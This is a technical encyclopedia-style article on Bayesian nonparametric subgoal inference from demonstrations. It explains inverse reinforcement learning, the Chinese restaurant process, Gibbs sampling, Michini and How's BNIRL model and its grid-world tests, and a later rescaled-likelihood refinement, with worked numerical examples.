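# Bayesian nonparametric inference of subgoals from demonstrations

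## Inferring rewards from behaviour and sorting data into an unknown number of groups

Bayesian nonparametric subgoal inference is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring the successive goals of a person or robot from a record of its behaviour. The record, or demonstration, is a set of state-action pairs, which show where the demonstrator was and what it did there. A drive through a town can be easier to explain as a series of short trips, each to a simple target, or subgoal, than by a single aim. The methods infer the subgoals, their number, and which actions served which subgoal. They draw on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and on Bayesian nonparametric statistics, which can sort data into groups without fixing their number beforehand.

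### A loop that no reward on position explains

Suppose a robot starts at a charging dock at the south end of a hall. It drives to a room on the east side, then to one on the north, then to one on the west, and returns to its dock. The rooms open only onto the hall, so the robot passes through the hall's middle cell four times, leaving it to the east, then north, then west, then south.

A single reward function that rewards the robot for being in certain positions cannot explain this trip. The middle of the hall is the same position on every visit, so the value of each direction from there is also the same. If east is the best way out on the first visit, it is still the best way out on the third. The only exception is a reward under which all four directions are equally good, but that gives the robot no reason to go east first, or to go anywhere.

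The difficulty remains even when the path does not cross itself. The loop in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012), the paper that introduced the subgoal approach, is on a 20 by 20 grid. The demonstrator starts at (10, 1), visits (19, 9), (10, 17) and (2, 9), and returns to (10, 1). These points lie on a ring, so the path need never cross itself. But the demonstrator can also stand still. Some cell on the ring has a reward at least as high as that of every other cell on it, and if moves are reliable, a demonstrator that has reached this cell does at least as well by staying there as by going round. Going round is equally good only if every cell on the ring has the same reward, and then going round backwards is equally good too.

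### Markov decision processes

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), written (S, A, T, γ, R). S is a set of states, such as the cells of a grid, and A is a set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s; on Michini and How's grid, a move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. R(s) is the reward for being in state s. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of future rewards. At γ = 0.99, the value used on that grid, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

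A policy π assigns an action to each state. Its value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s onward if it follows π, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′), summing over s′

The Q-function is the same expectation for an agent that takes some action a first and follows π after that:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summing over s′

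A policy is optimal if in every state it picks an action with the highest Q-value. From here on, Q means the Q-function of an optimal policy.

Suppose one cell in a corridor gives a reward of 1 per step, every other cell gives none, moves always succeed, and γ = 0.99. An agent that stays on the rewarded cell receives a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Ten cells away, Q is 90.4 for a step towards that cell, 89.5 for standing still and 88.6 for a step in the wrong direction. The wrong step lowers Q only slightly because the agent can correct it on the next move.

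This kind of policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the state, not on the time or on which rooms the robot has already seen. Every finite MDP has a stationary optimal policy, which is why the robot in the hall is a problem.

### Inferring the reward, and why the problem is ill-posed

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. In IRL, the analyst knows everything about the MDP except R, and looks for a reward that explains a demonstration. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived three algorithms for this problem. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they intended IRL for modelling how people and animals learn and for giving an artificial agent a reward to work from. Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, a doctoral thesis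 that extends the 2012 work, points out another advantage of learning a reward rather than a policy. If actions start to have different consequences, the old policy becomes invalid, but the analyst can still use the old reward to solve for a new one.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has too many solutions. If R(s) equals the same constant c in every state, every policy collects c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal and the constant reward fits any demonstration. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the observation that IRL is ill-posed to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell, and note that it remains so even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still introduces IRL with the warning that a reward of zero everywhere can explain the same behaviour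 as the true one. Michini and How add the practical complications that a demonstration may contain conflicting actions in the same state and that the demonstrator's degree of rationality is unspecified.

### Bayesian IRL and the softmax action model

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on finding one answer. They begin with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing any data. They then treat the demonstrator's actions as evidence and use Bayes' rule to compute a posterior, the updated distribution:

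P(R | demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration | R) × P(R)

Their motivating example is an agent in a state s₁ whose preferred action returns it to s₁ with probability 0.4 and takes it to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any one of the three states would explain the choice, so the behaviour doesn't determine which state has it. For goal-reaching tasks, they suggest a prior under which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones. The subgoal reward is an extreme case, with a positive constant at the subgoal and zero everywhere else.

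To get from a reward to the probability of a demonstration, one needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses. Ramachandran and Amir make the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ). Written out in full, as Michini and How have it, the rule is

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), summing over all actions a′

In the softmax action model, the confidence parameter β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. In the corridor, ten cells from the goal, β = 0 gives each of the three actions a probability of one third. At β = 1, the step towards the goal has probability 0.64, standing still 0.26 and the step away 0.10. At β = 5, the probability of stepping towards the goal rises to 0.99. Doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling β, which is one of several awkward features of the rule.

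The softmax model does rule out a constant reward. If every state has the same reward, all actions have equal Q-values and the demonstrator should move at random, so steady movement east is evidence against it. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point about maximum-entropy models, which are closely related to the softmax rule but also reward the agent for keeping its choices random. Much ambiguity remains, however. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem for the same family of models showing that, for any function Φ of the state, adding Φ(s) minus the discounted expected value of Φ at the next state to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged, so no amount of data can distinguish the two rewards. To narrow the possibilities further, the analyst has to restrict the form of the reward or fix a convention for Φ. Requiring subgoal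 rewards restricts the form severely.

Bayesian IRL alone does not help with the loop, though. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator follows a stationary policy, so they can multiply the probabilities of the individual actions to get the probability of the whole demonstration. For the robot in the hall, the four departures from the middle cell must then share one distribution over directions. Because the four directions are all different, the joint probability of the moves is highest when each direction has probability 1/4, so it is at most (1/4)⁴ = 1/256, whatever the reward. A model that let the goal change between visits could give each move a probability close to 1.

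There are several ways to let the reward change. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, mention work that adds a memory of the last goal visited to the state. If the state records which of the three rooms the robot has seen, one reward can be enough again, but these three yes-or-no facts multiply the number of states by eight, and someone has to know in advance which facts to record. Other researchers use options, which are reusable skills, each with a set of states where it may start, a policy to follow, and a condition for stopping. Michini and How kept the state as it was and divided up the demonstration instead. Their method, Bayesian nonparametric inverse reinforcement learning (BNIRL), partitions the state-action pairs into groups, each with its own subgoal.

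### The Chinese restaurant process

Anyone who divides a demonstration by hand has to decide how many groups to make. With one group, the limit of 1/256 applies again. If every action gets its own group, the fit can be excellent, but the result is worthless because it only lists the moves. A sensible prior over partitions should allow new groups but penalize them.

The Chinese restaurant process (CRP) is such a prior. Customers enter a restaurant with an endless supply of tables, and the first one sits at the first table. Each later customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or opens a new table with probability proportional to η, the concentration parameter. For the i-th customer,

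P(join a group of size n) = n / (i − 1 + η)

P(open a new group) = η / (i − 1 + η)

Suppose η = 1 and five items are split into groups of 3 and 2. The sixth item joins the larger group with probability 3/6, joins the smaller with probability 2/6, and starts a new group with probability 1/6. At η = 5, these probabilities would be 3/10, 2/10 and 5/10.

The chance that item i opens a group does not depend on how the earlier items are grouped, so the expected number of groups among N items is the sum of η/(η + i − 1) for i from 1 to N. At η = 1, this is about 5.2 for 100 items and 7.5 for 1,000. *Dirichlet Process* (Teh, 2010), an encyclopedia entry on the mathematics behind the CRP, shows that this number grows logarithmically with N and derives the variance. For 100 items at η = 1, the standard deviation is about 1.9, so the prior constrains the number of groups fairly loosely. Raising η to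 5 increases the expected number for 100 items to 15.7.

Teh calls the tendency of large groups to attract new members "rich-gets-richer". At η = 1, any particular division of five demonstrated actions into a group of four and a group of one has prior probability 1/20, against 1/60 for any particular division into three and two. Other things being equal, the prior therefore gives a higher probability to one long errand and one short one than to two of middling length. This difference comes from the formula, and nothing about errands justifies it.

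The CRP is also exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a partition does not depend on the order in which the items arrive. For example, if η = 1 and the first three items form group A and the last two form group B, the probabilities multiply to 1 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/60. If the items instead alternate A, B, A, B, A, the product is 1 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 2/5, which is also 1/60. Gershman and Blei (2011), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, prove the general case by showing that the probability depends only on the number of groups and their sizes. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, as Orbanz and Teh (2010) stress in *Bayesian Nonparametric Models*, because exchangeable items can still depend strongly on one another as long as their positions in the sequence carry no information.

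The prior does not depend on when things happen in a demonstration, so a robot that comes back to where it started poses no special problem. But the prior also makes a demonstrator who switches goals at every step no less plausible than one who finishes each errand before beginning the next, while most people would consider the second much more likely. The distance-dependent CRP, in which nearby items tend to share a group, is one way to include that expectation.

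The word "nonparametric" is slightly misleading, since the models do have parameters. Orbanz and Teh describe such a model as having "finite but unbounded dimension". Any finite set of data uses finitely many groups, but more data can always require more groups. The usual alternative is to fit a model with two groups, another with three and so on, and compare their scores. A Bayesian nonparametric analysis fits one model and estimates the number of groups from its posterior. Gershman and Blei caution that this does not solve the problem of model selection in general.

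### Drawing samples from the posterior

The CRP becomes a model of data when each group is given a parameter that governs the items in it. In BNIRL, the parameter is a subgoal and the items are actions. The groups and their parameters must then be inferred from the items. Checking every possible grouping is infeasible because ten items have 115,975 partitions and twenty have about 52 trillion.

Gibbs sampling avoids this problem by changing one unknown at a time while holding the rest fixed. The sampler removes one item from its group and treats it as the last to arrive, which exchangeability allows. For each existing group, and for a new one, it multiplies the CRP probability by the probability of the item under that group's parameter, then draws a group at random in proportion to the products. The sixth item, for example, had prior probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. Suppose its action has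 probability 0.1 under the larger group's subgoal, 0.6 under the smaller group's, and 0.3 under a subgoal freshly drawn for a new group. The products are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05, so the item now joins the smaller group with probability 2/3. After reassigning every item this way, the sampler redraws each group's parameter given its current members, then repeats the cycle. In the long run the draws follow the posterior.

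Michini illustrates the procedure with points in a plane that come from five Gaussian clusters. The sampler is not given the number of clusters, but it reaches five within 20 iterations, and the grouping hardly changes for values of η between 1 and 10,000. This is only partly reassuring about η, because a point's position in the plane provides a good deal of information about which cluster it came from, whereas a single step east is compatible with every subgoal to the east.

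It is also difficult to know when to stop sampling. Early draws depend on the starting point and successive draws resemble one another, so practitioners commonly discard the early draws and keep only every n-th one after that. Michini calls these strategies ad hoc and notes considerable debate over whether they have any theoretical or practical justification.

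## The original model: one subgoal for each group of actions

BNIRL groups the demonstrated actions with a Chinese restaurant process, gives each group a subgoal, and uses the softmax rule for the probability of every action in the group. The subgoal rewards are very simple, so the model has to explain a complicated demonstration almost entirely through the grouping.

### State subgoals and feature subgoals

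Michini and How define a state subgoal as a single state g of the MDP, with the reward function

R_g(s) = c if s = g, and 0 for every other state

where c is a positive constant. An agent with this reward heads for g and, if it can, stays there for ever. The robot in the hall does not stay in the east room, and BNIRL accounts for its departure by putting the next action in a different group. Because scaling the reward has the same effect as scaling β, an analyst can set c to 1 and adjust β alone.

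The analyst describes each state s by a list of whole numbers, Φ(s), and a feature subgoal is the set of all states whose list equals a given f. The reward is c anywhere in the set and zero outside it. If a cell's only feature is its room number, then "room 2" is a feature subgoal, and the robot achieves it by entering that room. A state subgoal would be a single cell in the room, so visits that ended in different cells could look like visits with different goals. State subgoals are the special case in which every state has its own yes-or-no feature, because then no two states share a list.

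A state must match every feature value in f to satisfy the subgoal. For example, if the six features are the distances to six landmarks, "three steps from the dock" cannot be a subgoal, because f must also specify the other five distances. How much broader a feature subgoal is than a single state depends on the features, which BNIRL does not choose.

### How the model generates actions

The model describes how a demonstration could have come about, one action at a time:

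1. The demonstrator is in state sᵢ.
2. It picks an existing or new group zᵢ for its next action by the CRP rule.
3. If the group is new, it draws a subgoal for the group from P(g), the prior over subgoals.
4. It draws an action aᵢ from the softmax policy for the group's subgoal.

The model is better understood as a way of scoring explanations than as a theory of how people plan. Taken literally, it is a strange account of behaviour, because the demonstrator reconsiders its goal before every step and favours goals in proportion to how often it has already pursued them. Under the CRP, any two actions share a group with prior probability 1/(1 + η), whether they are consecutive or a hundred steps apart. At η = 1 this probability is one half.

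It also leaves out how the demonstrator gets from one state to the next. Michini and How present the softmax rule as the likelihood of state-action pairs, but Šošić and colleagues point out that it gives only the probability of the actions given the states. Steps 1 to 4 take each sᵢ as given. To simulate a whole demonstration, one would have to add the transition function T and keep the actions in order.

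Write a, s, z and g for all the actions, states, group assignments and subgoals together. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the joint distribution:

P(a, z, g | s) = ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g(zᵢ)) × P(z) × ∏ⱼ P(gⱼ)

The first product is the likelihood. It has one factor for each action, and g(zᵢ) is the subgoal of that action's group. P(z) is the CRP probability of the whole partition, and the last product has one factor for each group. Michini and How instead write the CRP term as a product in which each assignment is conditional on all the others. By the chain rule, each should be conditional only on the assignments before it, though they do refer back to this correct sequential rule in the text next to their formula.

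Suppose an agent makes five moves in a corridor, three to the right and two to the left. There are two possible subgoals, one at each end, with equal prior probability. A move has probability 0.9 under the goal it leads towards and 0.1 under the other, and η = 1. One explanation puts all five moves in a single group with the right-hand goal. Its likelihood is 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.0073, the CRP probability is 1/5 and the subgoal prior is 1/2, so the joint probability is about 0.0007. Another explanation puts the rightward and leftward moves in separate groups, each with the matching goal. The likelihood rises to 0.9⁵ = 0.59, while the CRP probability falls to 1/60 and the subgoal prior to 1/4. The joint probability is about 0.0025, which is 3.4 times as high as for the single group.

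Splitting the moves raises the likelihood by a factor of 81, but the prior probability falls by a factor of 24. Michini and How credit the CRP with controlling complexity, and it accounts for a factor of 12 here. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the subgoal prior, whose penalty can be much larger. With 50 equally probable candidate subgoals, it divides the joint probability by 50 for each additional group, whatever the value of η.

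### Reassigning actions and redrawing subgoals

The sampler starts with all the actions in one group, which has a randomly drawn subgoal. In every iteration it redraws the subgoal of each group and then the group of each action. The rule for an action is

P(zᵢ = j | everything else) ∝ P(zᵢ = j | z₋ᵢ) × P(aᵢ | sᵢ, gⱼ)

where z₋ᵢ stands for the assignments of all the other actions. For a new group, gⱼ is a fresh draw from P(g).

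Suppose the sampler has just removed a rightward move from its group. As before, the move has likelihood 0.9 under a right-hand goal and 0.1 under a left-hand one. Group A has a right-hand goal and two other members, group B has a left-hand goal and four members, and η = 1. The candidate subgoal for a new group happens to be on the right. The weights are

- group A: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- group B: 4 × 0.1 = 0.4
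- new group: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

These add up to 3.1, so the move joins A with probability 0.58, joins B with probability 0.13 and starts a new group with probability 0.29. Group sizes alone would have given 0.29, 0.57 and 0.14. A fairly clear action is enough to outweigh B's larger size. If both goals explained the move equally well, it would most likely join B because B is larger.

The new group has a 29% chance of being chosen even though it would add nothing to the explanation, since group A already has a right-hand goal. That chance depends on the random draw of the candidate subgoal. If the candidate had been on the left, the new group's weight would have been 0.1 and its probability 4%. Small redundant groups like this appear and disappear during sampling, so the number of groups in a single draw is a poor estimate of the number of goals.

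Once the actions are in groups, the sampler redraws each subgoal by the rule

P(gⱼ | everything else) ∝ P(gⱼ) × ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, gⱼ), multiplying over the actions in group j

In the 2012 paper, Michini and How print a sum over the actions here, but it should be a product. The model assumes that the actions in a group are independent once their subgoal is known, and the probabilities of independent events multiply. Chapter 4 of Michini's thesis derives the rule from the same assumption and from a joint distribution that multiplies the likelihoods, which also implies a product. Šošić and colleagues use a product at the corresponding place in their own model.

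The difference matters to anyone who implements the method from the paper. Suppose a group contains ten rightward moves, each with probability 0.9 under a right-hand goal and 0.1 under a left-hand goal, and the sampler has to choose between the two goals with equal prior probabilities. With a sum, the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the right-hand goal, the same as after a single move. Further rightward moves would not change these odds, and the sampler would pick the wrong goal a tenth of the time. With a product, the odds are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. In the published experiments the subgoals settled on the correct cells, which would be surprising with a sum, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

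### Why the candidates are states the demonstrator visited

In principle any state could be a subgoal, but Michini and How restrict P(g) to the states, or for feature subgoals the feature lists, that occur in the demonstration. They call this restriction a proposition, but it assumes that the demonstrator reached each of its subgoals at some point. The route can be inefficient, but the assumption fails if, for example, the recording stops just before the demonstrator reaches a doorway that was its subgoal. Goals that people never reach are a serious difficulty for the method.

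The main reason for the restriction is to reduce the computation needed for planning. Calculating the likelihood of an action under a given reward requires Q, and calculating Q requires solving the MDP for that reward. Most IRL methods search over continuous reward parameters. They propose parameters, solve the MDP, compare the resulting policy with the demonstration, adjust the parameters and solve again. Every iteration has a new reward function and so requires a new solution, and there is no fixed limit on the number of iterations.

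BNIRL has a finite list of possible rewards, one for each candidate subgoal, and the list doesn't change during sampling. The algorithm can therefore solve the MDP for every candidate before sampling begins, then look up the stored Q-values for a state whenever it needs a likelihood. The list would be finite even without the restriction to demonstrated states, but it would have one entry for every state in S. The restriction limits it to the number of distinct states in the demonstration. On a 20 by 20 grid, a demonstration with 75 state-action pairs requires at most 75 solutions instead of 400, and fewer if the demonstrator passed through some cells more than once. A demonstration of the same length on a grid with a million cells would still require at most 75.

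However, each of those solutions would take much more computation. Šošić and colleagues say that the computation required for value iteration, a standard way of solving an MDP, is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. The restriction reduces how many times the algorithm has to plan, but each plan still covers the whole state space. *Scalable reward learning from demonstration* (Michini, Cutler and How, 2013) addresses this with approximations that avoid calculating optimal value functions.

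The prior depends on where the demonstrator went, even though those states are part of the data. Šošić and colleagues note that this makes the prior conditional on the visited states. This is consistent with their reading of BNIRL, in which the states are given and only the actions need explaining. But the generative story can't be taken quite literally, because the demonstrator would have to know every state on its route before drawing its first subgoal.

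### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Michini and How prove a theorem about the 0-1 loss, a strict measure of error that is 0 if the estimated assignments and subgoals are all exactly correct and 1 otherwise. (The 2012 paper swaps these two values, and Michini corrects them in the thesis.) If the model generated the demonstration, the mode of the samples minimizes the expected 0-1 loss as the number of iterations goes to infinity. The mode is the sampled combination of z and g with the highest posterior probability.

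The expected loss of any estimate is one minus the posterior probability that the estimate is exactly right, so the best estimate is the combination with the highest posterior probability. All the probabilities in the two sampling rules are above zero, so the sampler can move between any two combinations and its draws eventually follow the posterior. With enough draws, the best combination among the samples is therefore the best combination overall.

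The theorem is limited by its assumption that actions come from a CRP over subgoals and a softmax policy, with the values of η and β that the analyst has chosen. A person driving through a town does not choose actions this way. For such a demonstration, the sampler still converges to the posterior, but the theorem does not guarantee that the posterior is close to the driver's actual goals.

The theorem also gives no convergence rate. Michini and How say the rate depends on how quickly the Gibbs sampler approaches the posterior, and they leave that question to the literature on sampling. In practice, they judge convergence by inspecting their experimental results.

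Even the minimum expected loss can be close to 1. If a demonstration has hundreds of actions, many of which could belong to either of two groups, the best combination can still have a tiny posterior probability. Some of this is harmless, because exchanging the names of two groups gives a different z but the same explanation, and Michini and How note that the sampler only needs to find one of these equivalent modes. But the 0-1 loss also assigns the same loss to an estimate with one misplaced action as to an estimate with every subgoal wrong.

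The mode can even have a grouping that is less probable overall than another. In the example of five moves in a corridor, this happens if there are 20 equally probable subgoals, ten at each end, and all the subgoals at the same end explain the moves equally well. The best combination with one group then has a joint probability about three times as high as the best with two, because the prior probability of the second group's subgoal is 1/20 instead of 1/2. But when the probabilities are summed over all possible subgoals, the division into rightward and leftward moves is about three times as probable as the single group. Most of its probability is spread over 100 equally good pairs of subgoals, and the mode can include only one pair. For an analyst who wants to know how many goals a demonstrator had, the whole set of samples is therefore a better guide than the mode.

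### Three tests on a 20 by 20 grid

Michini and How tested BNIRL on three problems, all on a 400-cell grid with walls. The agent could move in eight directions or stay in place. Michini adds in the thesis that when a move missed the chosen direction, it went in an adjacent one. The simulated demonstrators always chose an optimal action for their current reward.

The measure of success was the policy loss, the number of demonstrated state-action pairs for which the learned policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's. This is separate from the 0-1 loss in the theorem. A method can have a low policy loss with the wrong subgoals, as long as they lead to the same actions.

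In the first test, the demonstrator visited the subgoals (10, 12), (2, 17) and (2, 2) in that order. The test used only the state-subgoal version of BNIRL. Its policy loss, averaged over 25 runs, reached a minimum after about 40 iterations, and the mode had subgoals at the three correct cells. Actions whose subgoal was ambiguous still had no settled group after 100 iterations. This is expected, because the sampling rule assigns such actions according to group sizes and chance.

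Recovering the three cells exactly is a good result, but the problem suited the method. The demonstrator had a sequence of point-like goals and reached all of them, so the correct answers were certain to be among the candidates.

In the second test, Michini and How gave the advantage to the competing methods. They described each cell by its distances to six landmarks, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, and defined a single reward as a weighted sum of the six distances with random weights. The data were five demonstrations of 15 actions each, all starting at (15, 1). Three other methods learned from the same data:

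- a method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which looks for a reward whose optimal policy matches the demonstrator's feature values on average
- maximum margin planning, which chooses a reward to minimize a loss between predicted and observed actions
- the Bayesian IRL of Ramachandran and Amir

All three assume one fixed reward, which was true here. The first two, and both the state and feature versions of BNIRL, reached the same minimum policy loss within 20 iterations, while Bayesian IRL took about 100. BNIRL therefore did as well on this measure even though it assumed the wrong kind of reward. A plausible reason is that a reward that changes gradually with distance tends to send the agent towards its highest point, and over 15 steps that path looks much like one to a subgoal at or near the last cell.

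The third test was the loop around a ring of four subgoals, starting and ending at (10, 1). It again used five demonstrations, but this time the four subgoals served as the landmarks for the distance features. The policy loss of the three single-reward methods did not converge, as expected from the argument about the ring. Both versions of BNIRL performed almost exactly as before, and the mode contained the four true subgoals.

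BNIRL worked on both the second and third tests, although only one of them has data that satisfy the assumptions of the older methods. Michini and How say the older methods would also have worked on the loop if someone had divided up the demonstrations by hand or added a temporal element to the reward. They did not test those alternatives, so the comparison shows only the advantage of automatic grouping over no grouping.

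The policy loss is a more serious weakness of these experiments. Michini and How measured it on the same state-action pairs that the methods had learned from, so it shows how well each method fits the data, not how well it would predict the demonstrator elsewhere. Such a measure favors flexible models. Suppose a demonstrator wanders aimlessly around a small room until it has visited every cell. Each step it takes is optimal for a candidate subgoal in the next cell. Given enough groups, BNIRL could therefore match every action of a demonstrator that has no goals. The CRP prior discourages using that many groups, but the policy loss does not penalize them.

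It is also unclear how the policy loss applies to several rewards at once, because Michini and How define it in terms of "the learned reward function", in the singular. The natural extension is to check each action against the subgoal of its own group. If they did that, BNIRL had already used each action to choose its group, whereas a single-reward method has to commit to one policy for all the actions. This doesn't affect the finding that BNIRL located the four subgoals of the loop, which is better evidence for the method than its low policy loss.

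A test of generalization would have required a way to choose a subgoal in a state outside the demonstration. Michini and How propose a rule for this, but it fails because the CRP does not depend on where the new state is. They also suggest using the subgoals as waypoints, followed in the order the demonstrator reached them. That order has to come from the recording, since the model discards it.

The tests also don't show how BNIRL handles a demonstrator's mistakes. The softmax rule is meant to allow for them, but every demonstrator in the tests was optimal, partly because Abbeel and Ng's method requires it. Michini and How do not report the values of β and η they used on the grid, or how much the results depended on them. They describe the results as "by no means exhaustive" and leave human demonstrators to later work.

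### Run times

BNIRL starts slowly but has fast iterations because it does all its planning in advance. Michini and How timed the four methods on the second test, and Michini's thesis adds the number of iterations each one needed and the total time. The last column below, calculated from the first two columns of figures, gives the number of iterations after which a method and BNIRL would have taken equally long.

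| Method | Set-up (s) | Per iteration (s) | Iterations to converge | Total (s) | Break-even (iterations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNIRL | 15.3 | 0.21 | 10 | 17.4 | – |
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.42 | 1.65 | 10 | 16.9 | 10 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.41 | 1.16 | 20 | 23.6 | 16 |
| Bayesian IRL | 0.56 | 3.27 | 105 | 344 | 5 |

BNIRL, for example, starts 14.88 seconds behind Abbeel and Ng's method but gains 1.44 seconds per iteration, so it catches up after about 10 iterations. It catches up with maximum margin planning after about 16 iterations and with Bayesian IRL after about 5.

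These figures are only a rough guide, because the programs were unoptimized Matlab code and an iteration does not accomplish the same amount in each method. BNIRL and Abbeel and Ng's method nearly tie because Michini, as he explains in the thesis, chose an example where their total times would be similar, which makes it easier to see how differently the two methods use that time. The large gap between BNIRL and Bayesian IRL is more informative, although it comes mostly from the 105 iterations that Bayesian IRL needed.

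Which method is faster depends on the demonstration. If the demonstrator had visited twice as many distinct cells, BNIRL's set-up would have taken about 31 seconds, and the break-even point with Abbeel and Ng's method would have moved from 10 iterations to about 21, even if sampling had not slowed down. Michini expects BNIRL to be faster when the demonstration is short and has many subgoals, and slower when there is a lot of data and one reward explains it. BNIRL also has the practical advantage that its candidates do not depend on one another, so the planning can be done in parallel. In later experiments, Michini divided it among 25 processor cores, which is not possible for a method in which the next reward to try depends on the result of the previous iteration.

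## How strongly an action points to a subgoal

BNIRL weighs the size of each group against the softmax probability of an action under that group's subgoal. Šošić and colleagues argue that this probability is a poor measure of how well a subgoal explains an action, because it depends on the arbitrary size of the reward and on the layout of walls and corners. They think these flaws matter little for predicting actions but a great deal for locating subgoals.

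### The scale of the reward

If a demonstrator has two actions with Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9, and β = 10, the odds in favour of the better action are exp(10 × 0.1) = e, or about 2.7 to 1. If the analyst doubles the reward constant c, the Q-values become 2.0 and 1.8, and the odds rise to e², about 7.4 to 1. The goal and the best route haven't changed, but the analyst is now assuming a more skilled demonstrator.

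*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in a model of competing players. In that model, a player's behaviour depends only on Q divided by a temperature (which corresponds to 1/β), so a skilled player with little at stake behaves exactly like an unskilled player with a lot at stake.

Fixing c at 1 removes the ambiguity within a single problem, but the effect of β still varies with distance from the goal because discounting shrinks the Q-values. In the earlier corridor example, the probability of a step towards the goal from ten cells away was 0.64 at β = 1. From a hundred cells away it is only 0.46, although it is no harder to tell which way to go. A β that works well on a small map therefore may not suit a large one.

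Šošić and colleagues are wrong that adding a constant reward to every state causes the same problem. The constant raises all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, and the softmax rule depends only on the differences between them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that the rule gives the same policy when applied to Q as when applied to the advantage, which is Q minus the value of the best action.

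### False subgoals at walls, corners and endings

The second flaw comes from how the demonstrator's surroundings affect Q. For a subgoal g and any state other than g, one can write

Q(s, a) = c × D(s, a) × N(g)

D(s, a) is the expected discount on the first arrival at g, so it is close to 1 if the agent will get there soon. N(g) is the expected discounted number of visits to g from that arrival onward, inclusive. Only D depends on the action. N(g) multiplies every Q-value, as c does, so a high N(g) has the same effect as a higher β.

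N(g) is high when the agent can easily stay at the subgoal. Suppose there is no action for standing still, moves always succeed, and an agent that pushes against a wall stays in place. With γ = 0.99, an agent whose subgoal is next to a wall can collect the reward at every step, so N(g) = 100. If the subgoal is in the open, the agent has to step away and come back, so N(g) is about 50. The softmax rule therefore treats the same demonstrator as about twice as reliable when the subgoal is next to a wall.

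Šošić and colleagues illustrate the effect with a demonstrator that moves straight up a 20 by 20 grid. It has eight noisy moves and can't choose to stand still. The subgoal prior is uniform over all states, and a single subgoal has to explain the whole path. The softmax model gives high probability to cells along the top edge, the upper corners and cells near the end of the path, whereas one would expect the posterior to be highest in the upper part of the grid near the vertical centre line and to fall off smoothly to either side.

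The corners are plausible enough destinations to benefit from this effect. A diagonal move covers a row and a column at once, so an agent with more rows than columns left to cross can go straight up for a while without lengthening its trip to a corner. The peak at the end of the path instead arises because D is larger for nearby subgoals, which makes the demonstrated moves look more decisive. Šošić and colleagues object that the recording may have stopped before the demonstrator arrived, and argue that an analyst who wants to favour nearby subgoals should build that preference into the prior.

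The example overstates the problem for BNIRL as Michini and How used it. They allowed only visited states as subgoals, so a corner that the demonstrator never entered would not be a candidate. Their grid also had an action for staying in place, which should reduce the advantage of walls. But the preference for nearby subgoals remains, and walls still matter when the demonstrator walks along one.

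Šošić and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which the agent reaches the same final state whatever it does. They expect the softmax model to give that state a high likelihood as a subgoal because the agent visits it so often. But if actions have no effect, they all have the same Q-value, and the softmax rule gives them equal probabilities under every subgoal. Frequent visits create a false subgoal only if the agent's actions affect when it arrives.

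### Rescaling the Q-values

To correct both flaws, Šošić and colleagues rescale the Q-values in each state so that the best action has the value 1 and the worst has the value 0:

Q•(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − min Q) / (max Q − min Q), with the minimum and maximum taken over all actions in state s

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q•(s, a))

If all the actions have equal Q-values, Q• is the same constant for each of them and they are equally probable.

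They prove that replacing the reward R with xR + y, where x is positive and y is any constant, does not change the new likelihood. Every Q-value becomes xQ + y/(1 − γ). The second term cancels in the subtractions, and both x and N(g) cancel in the division. In the corridor, the rescaled values are 1 for a step towards the goal, about 0.50 for standing still and 0 for a step away, at every distance.

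β now has a fixed meaning. The odds of the best action against the worst are always exp(β), so β is the logarithm of those odds. An analyst who thinks that a demonstrator is nine times as likely to choose the best action as the worst can set β = log 9, or about 2.2. This doesn't fix the probability of the best action, which also depends on how many other actions there are and how good they are. In the corridor it is 0.69.

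With the rescaled likelihood, the posterior for the upward path extends along the demonstrator's line of travel, and the peaks at the edge and corners are weaker. In a second layout with several corridors, the posterior covers all the states in the three corridors on the right, as it should, since a subgoal anywhere in them would explain the path equally well. But in both cases, the only standard for judging the posterior is intuition. In their later tests against BNIRL, Šošić and colleagues changed both the prior over partitions and the likelihood, and they credit both for the improvement, so those tests don't show how much the rescaling contributes.

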